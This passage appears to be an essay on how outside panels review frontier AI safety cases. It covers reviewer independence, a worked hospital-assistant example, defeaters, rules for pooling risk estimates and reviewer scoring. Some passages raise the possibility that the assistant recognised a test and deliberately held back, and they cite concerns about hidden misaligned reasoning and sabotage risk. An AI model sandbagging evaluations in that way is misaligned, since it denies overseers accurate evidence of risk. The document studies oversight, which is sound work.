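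Gyges is right about METR's authority, since Anthropic chose to invite METR and could ask it to leave. The case against METR's judgment is less clear. Two months later, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, which a reviewer beholden to the company might have avoided doing. But METR agreed that the risk was low, and Anthropic had more at stake in that conclusion. Most of the evidence outsiders would need to judge whether METR was right to agree remains confidential.

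Friendships can also lead people to make similar errors, even when everyone is honest. People who share an office building, read the same papers and worry about the same dangers tend to overlook the same risks. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators cover financial and operational dependence, but a rule against thinking alike is much harder to write. Government evaluators like those the SAFE AI Act proposes would not depend on the company for access, but they would probably come from the same small circle of specialists.

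## Organising a safety case review step by step

Safety engineers already review safety cases in steps. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018), a guide to one way of diagramming safety arguments, includes a review process that T. Kelly published in 2007. A panel also needs rules for what its members do alone, what they share, and how they combine their opinions into one answer.

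Suppose the company with the hospital assistant asks five outsiders to review its safety case: two specialists in language models, a hospital network engineer, a crime analyst and a safety engineer. The board will accept at most a 2% chance of severe harm in the first year. It defines severe harm as an attack, made with the assistant's help, that closes an emergency department for a day. (This is milder than shutting down a whole hospital, so the limit is higher than the 1 in 10,000 in the company's original claim.)

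No controlled trial has tested these steps on frontier AI safety cases. In the table, "direct" means researchers have studied the step with people reviewing technical work. "Analogy" means the evidence comes from other tasks, such as forecasting or student discussions.

| Step | Evidence | Sign that it is going wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Divide the case into questions | Analogy: laboratory comparisons of tasks | Reviewers argue about the risk before they agree on what the claim means |
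| 2. Choose reviewers for each part | Direct: software inspections, the DeepMind review | Only one person, or nobody, can judge an important part |
| 3. Read and record alone | Direct: software inspections | Reviewers arrive at the first meeting without notes |
| 4. Collect private facts | Analogy: hidden-profile experiments | Everything on the list is already in the developer's file |
| 5. Test each objection | Partly direct: inspection meetings, conference reviews | An objection disappears and nobody knows why |
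| 6. Revise the estimates | Mostly analogy: forecasting and estimation | Estimates move together although nobody has given a new reason |
| 7. Combine them | Analogy: forecasting, plus arithmetic | Somebody proposes a formula after seeing the numbers |
| 8. Report dissent | No test, a few published examples | The board receives one number and no open objections |
| 9. Decide whether the risk is acceptable | No test, practice in other industries | Managers say that the panel made the decision |

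### Dividing the case and choosing reviewers

The reviewers first sort the questions the case raises into three kinds. Some are about claims they can check, such as whether the assistant failed all 40 attempts. Others require a search for faults, such as what the tests left out. The third kind is about the residual risk, which is how likely severe harm is once the company has repaired what it can.

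Some claims depend on unstated assumptions. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives an invented example in which a developer says it would need at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline. The developer supports this with separate claims about three activities, but those claims support the seven-day total only if each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends. Once somebody writes that assumption down, a reviewer can check it.

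Reviewers can use the developer's breakdown or make their own. Using the developer's is quicker but leaves out whatever the developer didn't think of. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers work out for themselves how the system could cause harm, then compare the result with the developer's list. A small panel might do this only for the worst harms.

The panel should also say separately whether the case supports its conclusion and how large the risk is, because a single yes or no can't convey both. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed about the risk but found the evidence inadequate. For instance, Anthropic had relied on a small survey about the model's use and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would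 probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. But it also considered later test results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

The organisation can appoint specialists for each part of the case or ask everyone to review all of it. Specialists find more in their own field, but their colleagues may be unable to confirm the findings, which is why the hospital panel has two specialists in language models. Barrett and colleagues suggest a mixture in which everyone reads the whole case once, then the most experienced member sorts the notes and gives each person a part that suits their background.

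People with a stake in the outcome, such as staff of the developer or a competitor, can still report faults, because others can check each one. They shouldn't contribute to the risk estimate, which nobody can check in the same way.

### Reading alone, then collecting facts

Before the panel meets, each reviewer reads the file alone and writes down faults, an estimate of the risk and the reasons for it. Software reviewers found more faults when they searched separately, and pairs who talked before writing down a number made worse estimates. An opening meeting would help newcomers understand the system, but a briefing on how it works, with no opinions about its safety, would give them most of the same help.

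The developer's own estimate could influence reviewers as much as a colleague's would. Barrett and colleagues suggest that reviewers judge the remaining risk and decide which parts of the case are weakest before reading the developer's views on either. The developer could put those views in an appendix that reviewers open only after recording their own.

A coordinator then asks each reviewer privately for relevant facts that aren't in the file. A written form takes little effort, but an interview may bring out facts that a specialist considers too obvious to write down. Waiting for these facts to come up in discussion is the riskiest option, because groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows. The coordinator circulates the facts and faults without names, and withholds the estimates for now.

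### Testing each objection

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* distinguishes three types of defeater, and each needs a different reply:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. For example, a customer in an early trial may already have used the assistant to break into a clinic.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence itself. Perhaps the testers recorded some computer crashes as failed attacks.
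- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but questions what follows from it. The objection about the one-hour limit on the 40 attempts is of this type.

Someone other than the person who raised an objection should check it and mark it as confirmed, refuted or open. This is slower than voting, but a vote could easily lose objections that only one reviewer had raised, just as software teams tended to lose faults that only one member had found. The person who raised the objection should see the checker's reasons before anyone closes it, and be able to keep it open in the final report.

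One confirmed objection can be enough to reject a case that everyone else likes. The NeurIPS conference used such a rule in a 2021 experiment in which two committees reviewed the same papers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). A paper needed only one committee's approval, unless it had a "fatal flaw". The conference rejected four papers for such flaws even though one committee had accepted them. The committees disagreed about whether flaws in two other papers were fatal, so they jointly set conditions, and the conference eventually accepted both. A safety panel could copy the rule about fatal flaws, but it should start from the opposite presumption, that the system is unsafe.

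In the hospital review, one of the language-model specialists raises an undercutting defeater. In 6 of the 40 attempts, the assistant found a password on the copied network and then stopped. It may have recognised the test and held back, or the passwords may have opened nothing useful. The company can check what the passwords opened and rerun those attempts from the point where the assistant stopped.

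### Revising the estimates

Even experienced risk analysts can differ enormously at this step. In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (2002), Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues report on seven expert teams that analysed the same ammonia storage plant. All the teams identified the most important hazards. But for one accident, at an arm used to load or unload ammonia, their estimates of the yearly frequency ranged from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 500, a factor of 14,000.

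Many of the differences came from the teams' assumptions. For pipelines, they considered different lengths of pipe, took failure rates from different sources, and sometimes ignored that a part was in use only some of the time. The teams that estimated probabilities still largely agreed on how to rank the hazards. This evidence about expert verdicts is unusually direct, and it concerns pipes and tanks, which engineers have used for generations. Reviewers of a new AI system could easily differ by as much.

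Before revising their totals, the reviewers should therefore write down the assumptions behind them. A reviewer who expects 50 serious attempts to misuse the assistant, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing severe harm, will estimate a total risk of about 1%. Another who also expects 50 attempts but gives each a 1 in 225 chance will estimate about 20%. They disagree only about how likely each attempt is to cause severe harm, so a further test of the assistant might settle the disagreement.

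Some safety engineers would rather avoid such numbers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews in which 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of calculating confidence in a safety case and only one had a positive view. Barrett's team reported its judgments of the evidence in words, such as "weak confirmation". But the chemical teams meant different things by "likely" and "catastrophic", so words can hide disagreement. Numbers are probably better if reviewers give reasons for each one and nobody treats it as a measurement.

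The reviewers can revise their estimates privately, as in the Delphi and IDEA methods, or try to agree on a single figure. A single figure is simpler for the board, but trying to agree on one puts pressure on any reviewer who is worried when the others are not.

### Combining five estimates

Suppose the panel hasn't yet looked into the passwords, and the five reviewers put the chance of severe harm at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 20%. There are three common ways to combine these:

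- The mean is (0.1 + 0.5 + 1 + 2 + 20) / 5, or 4.7%.
- The median, the middle estimate, is 1%.
- The log-odds average, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls logarithmic pooling, starts by turning the estimates into odds of 1 to 999, 1 to 199, 1 to 99, 1 to 49 and 1 to 4. Averaging the logarithms of these odds is the same as multiplying the odds together and taking the fifth root. The result is about 1 to 83, or 1.2%.

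With a limit of 2%, the company can't release the assistant if the panel uses the mean, but can if it uses either of the others. The rules also give the worried reviewer very different amounts of influence:

| Rule | Result | What the worried reviewer must say to take the panel above 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.7% | More than 6.4% |
| Log-odds average | 1.2% | More than 77% |
| Median | 1% | No estimate is high enough |

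If managers see the five estimates before choosing a rule for combining them, they can pick the rule that gives the result they want and find a respectable argument for it. To defend the lower figures, they could cite *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, which explains that random errors push the mean towards 50%. Someone who should say 1% can mistakenly say 10%, but can't go below zero. The median avoids this problem, and the log-odds average arguably does too.

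To defend the mean, they could cite *Average probabilities, not log odds*, which points out that a single unreliable source can move a log-odds average arbitrarily far. One overconfident reviewer could therefore bring a dangerous system under the limit. If the most confident of the five had said one in a million instead of 0.1%, the log-odds average would have fallen from 1.2% to 0.3%, while the mean would have stayed at 4.7%.

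*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows, for two sources, that each rule is correct under certain conditions. The mean is correct when the sources describe equally likely alternatives, only one of which applies. The log-odds average is correct when, for example, both sources exaggerate the strength of their evidence by a factor of two.

If reviewers have independent evidence and started from the same probability, the correct method is to multiply their odds and then correct for counting that starting probability more than once. With five reviewers, the result depends heavily on the starting probability. The hospital reviewers' combined risk estimate would be 2.4% if they had all started from 1%, but 0.15% if they had started from 2%. Nobody recorded their starting probabilities, and their evidence isn't independent because they all read the same file.

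The mean fits the hospital panel best, because the reviewers mainly disagree about which of two possibilities is true. If the assistant held back in the tests, the risk may be about 20%. If it didn't, the other four reviewers' average of 0.9% is more reasonable. If q is the probability that it held back, the overall risk in percent is 20q + 0.9(1 − q), which exceeds 2% when q is more than about 6%.

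The mean gives the same result as setting q at 20%, simply because one reviewer in five raised the objection. The log-odds average corresponds to a q of 1.5%, and the median to 0.5%. None of these figures comes from looking at the passwords, which is why the panel has to examine the worried reviewer's reasons before averaging anything. Here is how the estimates might change after the check:

| | Before the check | The passwords were useless | The assistant held back |
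|---|---|---|---|
| Five estimates | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 20% | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% | 8%, 10%, 15%, 15%, 20% |
| Mean | 4.7% | 0.9% | 14% |
| Log-odds average | 1.2% | 0.6% | 13% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 15% |

After the check, all three rules lead to the same decision. If the check can't settle the question in time, the reviewers can estimate q directly, which is a narrower task than estimating the total risk.

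The organisation should still choose a rule for combining estimates before anyone gives one, in case a disagreement remains. Forecasting offers some support for log-odds averages. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which pushing these averages further from 50% improved scores in forecasting tournaments. But those forecasters got regular feedback, and their errors did not risk closing emergency departments. The mean is safer here because one serious concern can raise it above the limit. However, one careless reviewer can do the same, at least until somebody checks that reviewer's reasons.

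### Reporting dissent and making the decision

The board should receive all five estimates, the combined figure, and every unresolved objection with the arguments on both sides. If the reviewers have to agree on a single text, they may leave out whatever they couldn't agree on, although that text would be easier to read.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* together with reviews by an internal team and by METR. They said they didn't endorse every concern in the reviews and had chosen not to wait for agreement. METR (2025) thought the model could in theory be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without this becoming obvious in the tests. It considered this unlikely and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but publishing the review lets readers see its remaining concerns.

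The panel estimates the risk, and somebody else has to decide whether to accept it. The 2% limit depends on who might suffer, who benefits and how much, so it isn't a technical finding, and reviewers have no special authority on those questions. Letting the panel decide would, however, be faster and would take the decision away from people who profit from a release. Barrett and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's view that society should decide which harms count as severe, but reply that the company must still make clear what scale of harm its safety case covers.

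The decision-maker could be a chief executive, a board committee or a regulator. A chief executive can act fastest but has the most to gain from a release, while a regulator is the most independent but usually can't block one. Whoever decides should sign a statement that lists the open objections and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

The statement should also specify when the approval ends. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers are constantly trying to give their models abilities that could invalidate an old safety case, such as better awareness of their own situation. The hospital assistant's approval might lapse if the company gives it new tools, or if its filter starts missing more than 2% of disguised requests.

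### A lead reviewer, a vote or two teams

The same steps can work with one expert in charge, a panel that votes, or two separate teams. The ratings in this table are judgments based on the evidence from other fields, since no study has compared the three on safety cases:

| | Lead reviewer with two challengers | Panel of five that votes | Two teams of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Best if the lead really is the ablest, poor if not | Steadier, but can outvote the one person who is right | Shows when the verdict depends on who gives it |
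| Speed | Fastest | Slower, since five people must meet | Similar to one team, plus time to compare results |
| Cost | Three people | Five people | Six people and a coordinator |
| Independence | Low if the challengers start from the lead's view | Good until discussion begins | Highest if the teams share no drafts |
| Accountability | Clear | Each member can point to the majority | Each team answers for its report, but the board must choose between them |

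A lead reviewer can follow the whole argument, notice when one part contradicts another, and take personal responsibility for the result. If a relevant track record shows that this person is much better than the others, a vote might only make the judgment worse. The challengers search for faults separately and write counter-cases, as in the DeepMind review.

But the lead may not listen to the challengers. The NeurIPS organisers asked senior committee members to read the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that members judged the other committee right in only 7% of their answers, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and called the paper borderline in 48%. The members who answered may have been more diligent than those who didn't, so some may have been right not to change their minds. Still, it would be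 sensible to let challengers send unresolved objections directly to the board.

A voting panel protects the organisation from one bad judge and works even if nobody knows who the best judge is. It works well when the reviewers are about equally skilled and the question has two possible answers. In the hospital review, however, four members would vote that the risk was within the limit and one that it wasn't. The result would be the same whether the dissenter had estimated the risk at 3% or 90%.

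Even a unanimous vote can be misleading. For 24 of the 882 papers in the NeurIPS experiment, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

With two teams, the organisation can see this kind of disagreement before it acts. At NeurIPS, one committee sometimes found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. Splitting six reviewers into two teams needn't reduce the number of faults they find if the teams combine their lists. If each person has an independent 30% chance of spotting a fault, at least one of the six will spot it 88% of the time, whether or not they are split.

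The drawbacks are that each team has fewer specialists and somebody has to deal with conflicting verdicts. Averaging the verdicts would hide the conflict. It would be more useful for the teams to exchange objections and test those that only one team raised.

The teams should have no contact before that point. The pilot report went through several rounds of revision with both Anthropic's internal reviewers and METR, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that had no influence on the text or on each other.

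A company can duplicate only some of its reviews. NeurIPS had a second committee review 10% of its papers, which added about 10% to the workload. An AI company could have a second team review a random sample of its safety cases, or only the most important question in each case, such as why the assistant failed its 40 attempts.

### Scoring reviewers over time

Cooke's seed questions test whether experts judge their own uncertainty well. An organisation that regularly reviews safety cases can also test how well its reviewers find faults. It can plant ten faults in a copy of an old case, ask each reviewer to search it alone, and count the faults they find and their false alarms. Real faults that earlier reviewers overlooked are better than invented ones, which may be too easy to find. If the organisation plants faults in a live case, it must remove them before anyone makes a decision.

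One such test isn't enough to rank people. A reviewer who finds 6 of 10 planted faults could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. After four tests, with 24 of 40 found, the range is still about 45% to 74%. The organisation shouldn't penalise false alarms heavily, or reviewers may stop reporting faults they aren't sure about.

Reviewers can also predict the results of tests that the company is about to run. For unlikely events, the Brier score barely separates a bad forecast from a terrible one. Suppose three reviewers give a 20%, 2% and 0.1% chance that the assistant will break into the copied network if it has a week, and it does. The logarithmic score, which Tammet and colleagues use to compare pooling rules, separates them much better. In its simplest form, it is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the reviewer gave to what actually happened:

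| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 2.3 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 10.0 |

Lower scores are better on both. If the organisation only counted correct yes-or-no predictions, all three reviewers would look equally wrong. The logarithmic score is infinitely bad for anyone who gives a zero probability to something that happens, so the organisation can set a lowest permitted forecast, such as 0.01%.

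Since skill on one subject may not carry over to another, whoever runs the review should score each reviewer's predictions separately for filters, hospital networks and criminal behaviour. They should also record which objections later turned out to be right. A reviewer who makes 15 predictions in each of four reviews a year would have 60 scored predictions after a year, divided among these subjects.
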